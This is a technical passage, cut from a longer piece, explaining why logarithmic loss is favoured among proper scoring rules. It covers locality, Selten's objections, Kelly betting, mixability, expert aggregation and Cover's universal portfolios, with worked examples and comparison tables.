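So $xf'(x)$ has the same value at any two positive probabilities whose sum is less than 1, since a third outcome can take the remainder. For any $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, we can choose a positive $z$ small enough that $x+z$ and $y+z are both less than 1, which gives $xf'(x)=zf'(z)=yf'(y)$. Hence $xf'(x)$ is a constant, $-c$, and integrating $f'(x)=-c/x$ gives $f(x)=-c\ln x$ plus a constant. $c$ must be positive, or the true forecast would not uniquely minimize the expected loss.

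With two outcomes the only condition is $pf'(p)=(1-p)f'(1-p)$, which relates the slope of $f$ at $p$ only to its slope at $1-p$. The loss $f(q)=(1-q)^2$, which is half the Brier loss, satisfies this condition because both sides equal $-2p(1-p)$. Locality adds no restriction here, since the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithm for a single coin toss. But two tosses have four possible results, so a smooth loss that is strictly proper and local for whole sequences must be logarithmic even when each symbol is binary.

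Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved the theorem in 1966, in a study of exam scoring. Statisticians often credit it to Bernardo (1979), whose *Expected Information as Expected Utility* showed that choosing the experiment with the highest expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, under a reasonable constraint on the utility function. The 1966 proof assumed that $f$ is differentiable. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, proved that this assumption is unnecessary if $f$ is strictly decreasing and makes the true forecast the unique minimum of the expected loss. For two outcomes, however, he found a strictly proper loss that jumps at 1/3 and 2/3.

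The logarithm is also not the only proper local loss if locality is defined more weakly. When the outcome is continuous, such as a temperature, the forecaster states a density, and the loss may depend on the density's slope and curvature at the observed value. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes proper losses of this kind that a statistician can compute without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to one. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) develops a similar idea for discrete outcomes, where the loss may also depend on the probabilities of an outcome's designated neighbours.

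### Is locality a reasonable demand?

McCutcheon defends locality with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads probability 0.7. If the die is rolled, Amy gives a six probability 1/3 and Beatrice gives it 1/2. Their forecasts for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for Amy and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for Beatrice. If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier loss is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's loss is higher because of her forecast for the die, even though it was not rolled.

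Locality is also consistent with Bayesian updating. When a Bayesian compares two forecasters, she multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in their logarithmic losses. The probabilities they gave to other outcomes don't affect the update.

Another advantage of logarithmic loss is that independent forecasts get the same total whether they are scored separately or jointly. In an example from McCutcheon, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both cities. A scorer can add the losses for the two cities or score one joint forecast over the four combinations of wet and dry. The joint forecasts give rain in both cities probabilities of 1/4 and 4/15, the products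 of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so both methods give each forecaster the same loss.

| Loss | Forecaster with 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecaster with 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, cities scored separately | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Brier, joint forecast | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Logarithmic, either way | 2.000 bits | 1.907 bits |

Under the Brier loss, which forecaster wins depends on whether the scorer treats the events one at a time or jointly. Under logarithmic loss, both methods give the same total because of the chain rule of probability. The chain rule also makes the joint score easier to compute. A knockout tournament with 64 players has $2^{63}$ possible sets of results, and a joint Brier score needs a probability for each. A joint logarithmic score needs only the forecasts for the 63 matches that took place.

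The choice of scoring function may change little in ordinary use. Bickel compared squared and logarithmic scores on five years of a Stanford exam, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four possible answers to each question. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.991 for whole exams and ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 for single questions. Agreement was weaker in an experiment that Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein published in 1970, in which 72 people forecast stock prices in five categories, with correlations from 0.768 to 0.938 across ten sessions. Averaging over many forecasts reduces the disagreement, so the choice of function matters more when a ranking depends on only a few.

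### The value of side information

Side information is anything a forecaster learns before she forecasts, such as a satellite picture. Its value under a given loss is how much it lowers the smallest expected loss she can achieve. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) examined which losses make this value well defined. Their framework lets the forecaster choose from any set of actions, not only probabilities.

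The only condition is the Data Processing Axiom. Let $X$ be the outcome, $Y$ the side information, and $T$ a relabelling of $X$ that keeps everything $X$ reveals about $Y$. The axiom requires that $Y$ improve forecasts of $T$ no more than it improves forecasts of $X$.

Suppose tomorrow has a 1/2 chance of sun, a 1/4 chance of rain and a 1/4 chance of snow, and a forecaster gets a reliable hint about whether it will be dry or wet. If she labels snow as rain, her labels still give as much information about the hint as the actual weather does.

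| Loss and task | Best expected loss without the hint | Best expected loss with the hint | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, sun, rain or snow | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Brier, snow labelled as rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic, sun, rain or snow | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Logarithmic, snow labelled as rain | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Under logarithmic loss, the hint is worth one bit whether or not the forecaster distinguishes rain from snow. The Brier loss violates the axiom because it makes the hint more valuable when the forecaster ignores that difference.

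Jiao and colleagues proved that if $X$ has at least three possible values, the axiom forces the value of side information to be a multiple of the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

which is the average drop in the entropy of $X$ when the forecaster learns $Y$. Logarithmic loss produces exactly this value. The proof looks at what happens when someone merges two outcomes. The axiom then gives an equation for the smallest expected loss as a function of the probabilities, and its only solutions are multiples of the entropy, apart from terms that are linear in the probabilities and cancel when one subtracts the two expected losses.

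With two outcomes there is nothing to merge, and swapping them is the only relabelling that preserves the information. The axiom therefore holds for any loss whose smallest expected value is concave and symmetric between the two outcomes, such as the Brier loss.

Jiao and colleagues argue that without the axiom a hint would have no single value, since $X$ and $T$ contain the same information about it. A critic can answer that forecasting sun, rain or snow is a different task from forecasting wet or dry. A road crew that salts the roads only for snow has no reason to value a hint equally in both tasks. The theorem is therefore most convincing when the labels have no importance of their own, as in compression, and less convincing when some mistakes are worse than others.

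### Betting

A bettor also has a use for logarithmic loss, and she needs no axioms to justify it. Suppose each round has $m$ possible outcomes and a bookmaker pays $m$ dollars for every dollar on the winner, which is fair if the outcomes are equally likely. The bettor divides her whole capital among the outcomes in proportion to her forecast. When $x_t$ occurs, her capital is multiplied by $m\,q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. If she starts with one dollar, then after $n$ rounds

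$$\log_2 \text{wealth} = n\log_2 m-\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The bettor's log wealth is $n\log_2 m$ minus her total logarithmic loss. This holds for every sequence, whether or not any source generated it. For example, a bettor who follows Laplace's rule on the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads multiplies her money by $2^4/20=0.8$. Her loss is 4.32 bits, so her log wealth is $4-4.32=-0.32$, which is $\log_2 0.8$.

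Odds other than $m$ to one change the wealth of everyone who bets this way by the same factor, so the ratio between two bettors' final fortunes is still the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the sequence. A bettor with a regret of 3 bits therefore ends with one eighth as much money as the best expert in the comparison class.

Kelly found that staking in proportion to the true probabilities is best whatever the posted odds, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. Let $r(x)$ be one divided by the payout on $x$. Without a cut these numbers add up to one, so they form the bookmaker's own forecast. A bettor who uses $q$ while the truth is $p$ then has an expected log growth per round of

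$$D(p\,\|\,r)-D(p\,\|\,q).$$

A bettor makes money in the long run if her forecast is closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, with closeness measured by divergence. Side information raises the best possible growth rate of her wealth by the mutual information between the side information and the outcome. Jiao and colleagues later derived the same quantity from their axiom.

The logarithm appears in Kelly's analysis because repeated bets multiply the bettor's capital, so the logarithm of her capital is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly insisted that it has nothing to do with how much she enjoys money. The argument from repeated bets holds only if she can reinvest her winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, so his bets no longer reveal his probabilities.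 A bookmaker's cut also breaks the simple identity, because the bettor may then do better to keep some money back.

### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten opposed using logarithmic scores to compare how well theories predict experiments. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that four axioms single out the Brier loss, up to scale and an added constant. He also objected that the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Under this loss, giving probability zero to an extremely rare event is, in his words, "an unforgivable sin" if the event ever happens.

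Logarithmic loss is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, even when none is zero. Suppose one theory gives an event probability 0.001, another gives it 0.000001, and the event occurs. The first theory's logarithmic loss is 9.97 bits lower, enough to outweigh a small advantage for the second theory on many other predictions. Their Brier losses are 1.996 and 2.000 on a scale from 0 to 2. Selten argued that such differences should not decide a comparison, because a theory usually gives no good reason to choose $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$.

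For a bettor or a coder, however, the cost is real. The bettor who staked a millionth of her capital on the winner has a thousandth of the money of the bettor who staked a thousandth, and the coder's file is about 10 bits longer. A forecaster can also limit the damage by mixing a small uniform share into every forecast:

$$\tilde q(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,q(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

The loss on any one symbol is then at most $\log_2(m/\varepsilon)$, and the added loss is at most $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ per symbol. For a coin and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these limits are 7.64 bits and 0.0145 bits per toss. If the forecaster knows there will be 1,000 tosses, she can set $\varepsilon=1/1000$, which limits the loss on each toss to 10.97 bits and adds at most 1.44 bits in total. This only partly answers Selten, because it helps a forecaster who can choose her own probabilities, while he was concerned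 with judging theories that other people had proposed.

McCutcheon replies that tiny probabilities rarely matter on average. Suppose a tossed coin has one chance in 100,000 of landing neither heads nor tails, and a forecaster gives this outcome a probability of $10^{-10}$. Her expected extra loss is about 0.00015 bits. Even a forecast of $10^{-50}$ raises it to only 0.0015 bits. The expected loss becomes large only for absurdly small forecasts, such as one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, which McCutcheon thinks deserve a large penalty. His reply is about expected loss, though, and in a single experiment the rare event either happens or does not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithm to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

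Selten's fourth axiom, neutrality, requires that if one of two theories is true, the extra expected loss of the false one does not depend on which one is true. The Brier loss satisfies this. Treating a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 as fair adds 0.32 to the expected loss, and so does treating a fair coin as if it landed heads with probability 0.9. Under logarithmic loss, the first mistake adds 0.531 bits and the second adds 0.737. Whether the two mistakes should be penalized equally is disputed, because a bettor who gives tails a probability of 0.1 on a fair coin loses more money than one who treats the biased coin as fair.

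McCutcheon also tests neutrality on joint forecasts. Suppose two independent events, $A$ and $B$, have true probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster gives both events probability 1/2, so she is wrong only about $A$. Another gives both 1/4, so she is wrong only about $B$. If we score only the event each forecaster got wrong, both have an extra expected Brier loss of 0.125. If we score their joint forecasts, the first has an extra loss of 0.0625 and the second 0.078, although neither forecaster made a new mistake. Their extra expected logarithmic losses are 0.189 and 0.208 bits, whether we score the single events or the joint forecasts.

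### Who prefers the Brier loss?

Meteorologists have long used the Brier loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that, among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgement Open also uses the Brier loss, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. A bounded loss is convenient in a contest because one confident mistake can't outweigh years of good forecasts. Shuford and his co-authors had the same concern about exams, asking how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. The Stanford course in Bickel's study nevertheless used logarithmic scoring.

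Many philosophers who study degrees of belief also favour the Brier loss. James Joyce argued in 1998 that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, their midpoint must be more accurate than either. Logarithmic loss violates this when there are three outcomes. The forecasts (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have the same loss when the first outcome occurs, and so does their midpoint. McCutcheon answers that moving probability between two outcomes that did not happen does not bring a forecast closer to the truth.

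*Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, discusses a method in which a person who receives new evidence adopts the beliefs with the lowest expected inaccuracy. With logarithmic loss, but not with the Brier loss, this method leads to the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs. A weakness of logarithmic loss here is that it depends only on the probabilities given to true statements. It therefore rewards honesty only if the person's probabilities have to add up to one, since otherwise she could give every statement probability 1 and incur no loss.

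The logarithm is the usual choice in language modelling, although *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) presents the Brier and spherical losses as alternatives and repeats Selten's complaint. With the Brier loss, a forecaster can still combine the advice of finitely many experts with constant regret, because the loss is mixable, a weaker property than the exponential concavity of logarithmic loss.

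## Why is logarithmic loss exponentially concave, and what does that give?

A loss $f$ is exponentially concave if $e^{-\eta f}$ is a concave function of the forecast for some constant $\eta$ above zero. For logarithmic loss in nats, $f(q)=-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so

$$e^{-\eta f(q)} = q^{\eta}.$$

The function $e^{-\eta f}$ is concave for every $\eta$ up to 1; for example, $\eta=1/2$ gives a square root. At $\eta=1$ it is a straight line, and above 1 it is convex, so 1 is the largest constant for which the loss is exponentially concave. With more than two outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and $e^{-f}$ is the probability listed for the outcome that occurred, which is again a linear function of the list.

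There is also a test with derivatives. The second derivative of $e^{-\eta f}$ is $\eta\,(\eta f'^2-f'')\,e^{-\eta f}$, so the loss is exponentially concave when

$$f'' \ge \eta\,(f')^2.$$

Exponential concavity requires $f''\ge\eta(f')^2$ for some $\eta>0$, while ordinary convexity only requires $f''\ge 0$. For logarithmic loss in nats, $f'=-1/q$ and $f''=1/q^2$, so the two sides of the first inequality are equal at every $q$ when $\eta=1$, and no larger $\eta$ works. In bits the loss is $-\ln q/\ln 2$, and the largest $\eta$ falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

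If a loss is convex, an average of several forecasts loses no more than the average of their losses. Exponential concavity guarantees more. For any weights $w_i$ that add up to one,

$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i q_i\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\eta f(q_i)} \;\le\; f(q_i)+\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The last step drops all terms of the sum but one, so it holds for every $i$, including the best forecast. Suppose two experts assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the outcome that occurred. Their average loss is 3.40 bits. Their average forecast, 0.455, has a loss of 1.14 bits, less than one bit above the better expert's 0.15.

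If the forecaster updates the weights correctly, the extra term appears only once for the whole sequence. One extra bit per round would be a poor guarantee over a long sequence.

### Mixing experts by Bayes' rule

The forecaster gives each expert $i$ a starting weight $w_i$ and, after each symbol, multiplies the expert's weight by $e^{-\text{loss}}$, using that expert's loss. Under logarithmic loss, this factor is the probability the expert gave to the symbol. Before symbol $t$, expert $i$ therefore has a weight proportional to $w_i P_i(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $P_i$ is the probability the expert's forecasts give to a whole sequence. This is Bayes' rule with $w_i$ as the prior probability that expert $i$ is the true source. The method does not require that any expert be the true source, or that a true source exist.

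Her forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts,

$$q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\frac{\sum_i w_iP_i(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{\sum_i w_iP_i(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

When we multiply these forecasts together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i w_iP_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\ge\; w_iP_i(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Taking logarithms shows that her total loss exceeds that of expert $i$ by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. With $N$ experts and equal weights, her regret is at most $\ln N$ nats, or $\log_2 N$ bits, on every sequence, whatever its length. For 1,000 experts, the bound is 9.97 bits.

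Take two experts who always give "1" probability 0.9 and 0.5, and the sequence 1110.

| Symbol | Weight of the 0.9 expert beforehand | Mixture's probability of "1" | Mixture's loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.757 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.312 |
| 0 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 2.657 |

The 0.9 expert gives the sequence probability 0.0729 and loses 3.78 bits, while the 0.5 expert gives it 0.0625 and loses 4 bits. The mixture gives it the average of these probabilities, 0.0677, and loses 3.88 bits. Its regret is 0.11 bits, well under the bound of 1 bit. The final "0" cuts the 0.9 expert's weight from 0.854 to 0.538.

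A compressor could instead use one bit at the start of the file to record which expert is better, then code with that expert's forecasts, for a total of 4.78 bits before rounding. The mixture gives a shorter code because it also includes the probability from the other expert. If 100 of 1,000 experts do equally well, the mixture's regret against them is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, instead of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

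In general, though, no method can guarantee an extra loss of less than $\log_2 N$ bits over the best of $N$ experts. Consider $N = 2^k$ experts, each certain of a different sequence of $k$ bits. Every forecaster loses at least $k$ bits on one of these sequences, while the expert certain of that sequence loses nothing.

If an expert gives probability zero to something that then happens, the mixture gives that expert zero weight from then on. The mixture's loss stays finite as long as some expert with positive weight gave the sequence a positive probability. A forecaster who copied the expert with the best record so far would suffer infinite loss if that expert gave probability zero to what happened next.

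### Larger pools of experts

An infinite list of experts needs unequal weights, such as $w_i=1/(i(i+1))$, which add up to one. With these weights, the regret against expert number 1,000 is at most $\log_2(1{,}001{,}000)$, about 19.9 bits. A continuous family, such as all coins of fixed bias, needs a further argument because no single member has positive weight.

The experts can also be combinations of other experts. Suppose the best forecaster for 10,000 symbols follows one of 1,000 experts at a time and switches three times. We can treat each such schedule as an expert. There are $\binom{9999}{3}\times 1000\times 999^3$ schedules, so a mixture over all of them has regret of at most about 77 bits against the best one. An algorithm by Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth does better when the best schedule keeps returning to a few experts. According to *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online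 Convex Optimization* (2026), its regret against $k$ switches among $m$ of the $N$ experts is of order $m\ln N+k$, up to logarithmic factors.

The forecaster has to average probabilities, which is not always the same as averaging parameters. Suppose one expert forecasts a temperature with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centered on 0 degrees, and another uses the same curve centered on 10 degrees. If the temperature is 0, the first expert loses 0.92 nats, using densities in place of probabilities. The equal mixture of the two curves has two humps and loses 1.61 nats. The same bell curve centered on the average, 5 degrees, loses 13.4 nats. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) similarly notes that the constant bound covers the loss of the mixed distribution but not the loss from using its mean as the forecast.

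### The aggregating algorithm

Vladimir Vovk extended this method to other losses in 1990. His aggregating algorithm needs a constant $\eta$ and starting weights that add up to one. In each round the forecaster:

1. collects the experts' forecasts $q_i$ and rescales the current weights to $v_i$, which add up to one;
2. computes a target for each possible outcome $x$, $g(x)=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i v_i e^{-\eta\,\ell(q_i,x)}$, where $\ell(q_i,x)$ is expert $i$'s loss if $x$ occurs;
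3. states a forecast whose loss is at most $g(x)$ for every $x$;
4. sees the outcome and multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$.

The third step is difficult because one forecast has to meet the targets for all outcomes at once. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if such a forecast exists for any weights and any expert forecasts. Under logarithmic loss with $\eta=1$, the target is $-\ln\sum_i v_iq_i(x)$, which is the loss of the weighted average, so the algorithm is the Bayesian mixture.

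Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, give a short proof of the regret bound. Let $L$ be the forecaster's total loss so far and $L_i$ that of expert $i$, and consider

$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{\eta(L-L_i)},$$

where $w_i$ are the starting weights. Before the first round all losses are zero, so the sum is 1. In each round, it changes by a factor of $e^{\eta\,\ell(q,x)}\sum_i v_ie^{-\eta\,\ell(q_i,x)}$, which is at most 1 if her forecast $q$ meets the target. The sum therefore never exceeds 1, and neither does any single term, which gives

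$$L-L_i\le\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{w_i}.$$

With equal weights, the regret is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. A larger $\eta$ gives a better bound, so the mixability constant of a loss is defined as the largest $\eta$ for which the loss is mixable.

For logarithmic loss this constant is 1. It can't be larger because, if two experts have equal weights and one is certain of 0 and the other of 1, both targets are $\ln 2/\eta$. The forecaster would then have to give each outcome a probability of at least $2^{-1/\eta}$. If $\eta$ is above 1, these probabilities add up to more than 1.

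### When the average is not the best combination

Exponential concavity requires the weighted average of the forecasts to meet the targets. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) explains that mixability only requires some forecast, not necessarily the average, to meet them, so every exponentially concave loss is also mixable, with a constant at least as large.

The squared loss $(p-x)^2$ shows the difference. Here $p$ is the probability of a 1 and $x$ is 0 or 1, so the loss is half the two-outcome Brier loss defined earlier. The derivative test requires $2\ge 4\eta(p-x)^2$, which holds for all forecasts only if $\eta$ is at most 1/2. But Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Integral Mixability*, note that the loss is mixable with constant 2, and they give a forecast that meets the targets:

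$$p=\frac12+\frac{g(0)-g(1)}{2}.$$

Suppose two experts with equal weights assign probabilities of 1 and 0.5 to the outcome 1. With $\eta=2$, the targets are 0.110 if a 1 occurs and 0.496 if a 0 occurs. The formula gives $p=0.693$, which meets both targets, with a loss of 0.094 if a 1 occurs and 0.480 if a 0 occurs. The plain average, 0.75, has a loss of 0.5625 if a 0 occurs, above the target. With 1,000 experts, the averaging method guarantees a regret of at most $2\ln 1000=13.8$ over a whole sequence, while the aggregating algorithm guarantees at most 3.5.

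The spherical loss is mixable but not exponentially concave for any $\eta$, because it is not even convex. Its graph curves downwards where the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability near zero, so the average of two forecasts can have a higher loss than the average of their losses.

Exponential concavity also depends on how the forecaster expresses her forecast. If she states log odds instead of probabilities, as in logistic regression, averaging her experts' numbers gives a different combined forecast, and logarithmic loss is no longer exponentially concave over the whole range of log odds. Its mixability constant is still 1, because mixability depends only on the available losses, not on how we label the forecasts. Mhammedi and Williamson (2018) stress this advantage in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent*.

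### Absolute loss

Under absolute loss the forecaster loses $|p-x|$, which is the probability of a wrong guess if she guesses 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. This loss therefore suits problems where she must commit to one answer.

Absolute loss is not mixable. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves this with two experts who make opposite predictions. In terms of probabilities, let one expert be certain of 0 and the other certain of 1, with equal weights. Both targets are then

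$$-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{2}.$$

Her loss is $p$ if a 0 occurs and $1-p$ if a 1 occurs, so the two possible losses always add up to 1. The two targets add up to less than 1 for every positive $\eta$, so no forecast can meet both. With $\eta=1$, for instance, each target is 0.380.

The forecaster can still use exponential weights and predict the weighted average, but she misses the target by a small amount in each round. For losses between 0 and 1, an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits this amount to $\eta/8$. Over $n$ rounds, her regret is therefore at most

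$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ reduces the second term but makes her slower to favour good experts. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/n}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, compared with 6.9 nats for logarithmic loss. At 40,000 rounds it doubles to 372, while the bound for logarithmic loss remains 6.9.

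No algorithm can avoid this growth. Suppose the outcomes are 10,000 fair coin tosses, and one expert always predicts 0 while the other always predicts 1. Whatever the forecaster does, her expected loss is 5,000. By chance, one expert will be right more than half the time, so the better expert's expected loss is about 4,960. The forecaster's expected regret is therefore about 40, and it grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

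Under squared loss, a forecaster who always predicts 1/2 loses 2,500 in total, far less than the better of these experts, whose loss is still about 4,960. Hedging between the experts lowers her squared loss but not her absolute loss.

van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012), in *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss*, cite earlier proofs that, under mild conditions, a bound on regret that does not grow with $n$ is possible only if the loss is mixable. Other losses without this property include the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, and, according to *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), the whole family of V-shaped losses.

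### Mixability as curvature

Van Erven and colleagues found a simple formula for the mixability constant of a smooth proper loss. It uses the function $G$ from the general description of proper losses, where $G(p)$ is the expected loss of a forecaster who states the true probability $p$. For logarithmic loss $G$ is the entropy $H$, here in nats. With two outcomes, the mixability constant is

$$\eta=\min_{0<p<1}\frac{H''(p)}{G''(p)},\qquad H''(p)=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

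or the greatest lower bound if there is no minimum. Both second derivatives are negative, so the ratio is positive. The loss is mixable with constant $\eta$ if $\eta G$ is nowhere more sharply curved than the entropy.

The formula follows from the tangent description of proper losses. A forecaster who states $q$ loses $a=G(q)+(1-q)G'(q)$ if a 1 occurs and $b=G(q)-qG'(q)$ if a 0 occurs. As $q$ varies, the point $(e^{-\eta a},e^{-\eta b})$ traces a curve. The experts' forecasts are points on this curve, and the targets correspond to a weighted average of those points. If the curve bulges outwards or is straight, such an average never lies beyond it, so for each pair of targets, some forecast meets both.

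The slope of the curve is

$$-\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\eta G'(q)}.$$

The curve must become steeper as $q$ rises to bulge outwards. The logarithm of the steepness is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\eta G'(q)$, and its derivative is $\frac1{q(1-q)}+\eta G''(q)$. This derivative must be at least zero for every $q$, which is the formula above. For logarithmic loss with $\eta=1$, the derivative is zero everywhere, so the curve is the straight line of points $(q,1-q)$.

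For squared loss, $G(p)=p(1-p)$ and $G''(p)=-2$. The ratio is $1/(2p(1-p))$, which is smallest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 2, the constant given by Korotin and colleagues. The full Brier loss is twice as large, so $G''$ doubles and the constant halves to 1.

The formula also helps explain why absolute loss fails. Its smallest expected loss is $\min(p,1-p)$, which has a corner at $p=1/2$, where a tiny change in belief can move the best forecast from 0 to 1. If we smooth the corner slightly, the curvature there is very large and the constant is close to zero.

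With more than two outcomes, the condition is that $\eta G(p)-H(p)$ is a convex function of the list of probabilities. For the full Brier loss $G(p)=1-\sum_x p(x)^2$. If we move probability between two outcomes and leave the others alone, the second derivative of $\eta G-H$ is

$$\frac1{p_1}+\frac1{p_2}-4\eta.$$

When both probabilities are 1/2, this is $4-4\eta$, so the constant can't be above 1. Van Erven and colleagues show that a constant of 1 works for any number of outcomes, which Vovk and Fedor Zhdanov first showed in 2009 with a longer proof.

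*The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) gives a quick way to calculate the constant for two outcomes. The constant is the reciprocal of the maximum, over all $p$, of $1-p$ times the derivative of the loss when a 0 occurs. For the spherical loss, this gives $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

| Loss, for two outcomes | Largest $\eta$ for exponential concavity | Mixability constant | Regret bound for 1,000 experts | Mixability constant after rescaling |
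|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, in nats | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.693 |
| Squared | 1/2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Spherical | none | 1.41 | 4.9 | 0.414 |
| Absolute | none | none | 186 at 10,000 rounds | none |

Squared loss has a smaller bound than logarithmic loss only because its losses are smaller numbers. A fairer comparison rescales each proper loss so that a correct and certain forecast loses 0 and the highest value of $G$ is 1. For a coin, this means measuring logarithmic loss in bits. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, after this rescaling, logarithmic loss has the largest mixability constant of any proper loss that meets their smoothness conditions. With $m$ outcomes, its constant is $\ln m$.

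Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson (2023), in *The Geometry of Mixability*, describe the same result geometrically. For each loss, they take the set of pairs of losses that a forecaster can achieve or do worse than. A smooth proper loss is mixable with constant $\eta$ if multiplying it by $\eta$ gives a set that can slide around inside the one for logarithmic loss, touching every point of its boundary without crossing it.

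Trust in the experts can be updated in ways other than exponential weighting. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, describe the exponential update as a compromise between favouring experts with low losses and staying close to the previous weights, with closeness measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They showed that other measures of closeness can also give constant regret. Mhammedi and Williamson later proved that none of these alternatives gives constant regret for a non-mixable loss, and that none has a lower worst-case bound than Kullback-Leibler divergence.

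### One forecast for several losses

Alexey Chernov and Vovk showed in 2009 that a single sequence of forecasts can have constant regret under each of finitely many losses, if all of them are proper and mixable. A forecaster whose readers care about different such losses can therefore give them all the same forecast, even though the aggregating algorithm uses the loss to choose its forecast.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, studied infinite lists of losses. For binary outcomes, they gave an algorithm whose regret is of order $n^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}/\eta$, up to factors of $\ln n$, under every mixable proper loss at once. Here $\eta$ is the constant of each loss. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $n^{1/3}$ rate, even with two experts. In the proof, they choose the loss after seeing the outcomes and place extra curvature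 exactly where chance favoured one expert.

The same algorithm can keep its regret constant for logarithmic and squared loss while meeting the weaker bound for all the other losses. If the losses are proper and bounded but not necessarily mixable, Liu and colleagues show that the regret can be at least $n/12$ for some loss, so the forecaster may keep falling further behind the better of two experts.

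### Universal portfolios

An investor can use the same method to divide money among assets. Let $r_{t,j}$ be the factor by which the price of asset $j$ changes on day $t$. If the investor puts a fraction $b_j$ of her wealth into each asset, her wealth changes by a factor of $\sum_j b_jr_{t,j}$. Minus the logarithm of this factor is her loss for the day,

$$f_t(b)=-\ln\sum_j b_jr_{t,j}.$$

Since $e^{-f_t(b)}=\sum_j b_jr_{t,j}$ is linear in $b$, this loss is also exponentially concave with constant 1. Logarithmic loss is the special case in which one asset keeps its value each day and all the others become worthless.

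Thomas Cover used this property in 1991 to compete with constantly rebalanced portfolios, which restore the same fraction of wealth in each asset every day. Such portfolios can grow even when no single asset does. Suppose one asset is cash, and the price of the other doubles on odd days and halves on even days. Holding either asset gains nothing over two days. An investor who puts half her wealth into each asset every morning multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on odd days and by 0.75 on even days, a gain of 12.5% every two days.

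Cover's universal portfolio spreads the starting money over all constantly rebalanced portfolios and then moves no money between them. The investor's wealth is the average of these portfolios' wealths, just as a mixture's probability is the average of the experts' probabilities. Vovk and Chris Watkins showed in 1998 that the universal portfolio is a case of the aggregating algorithm.

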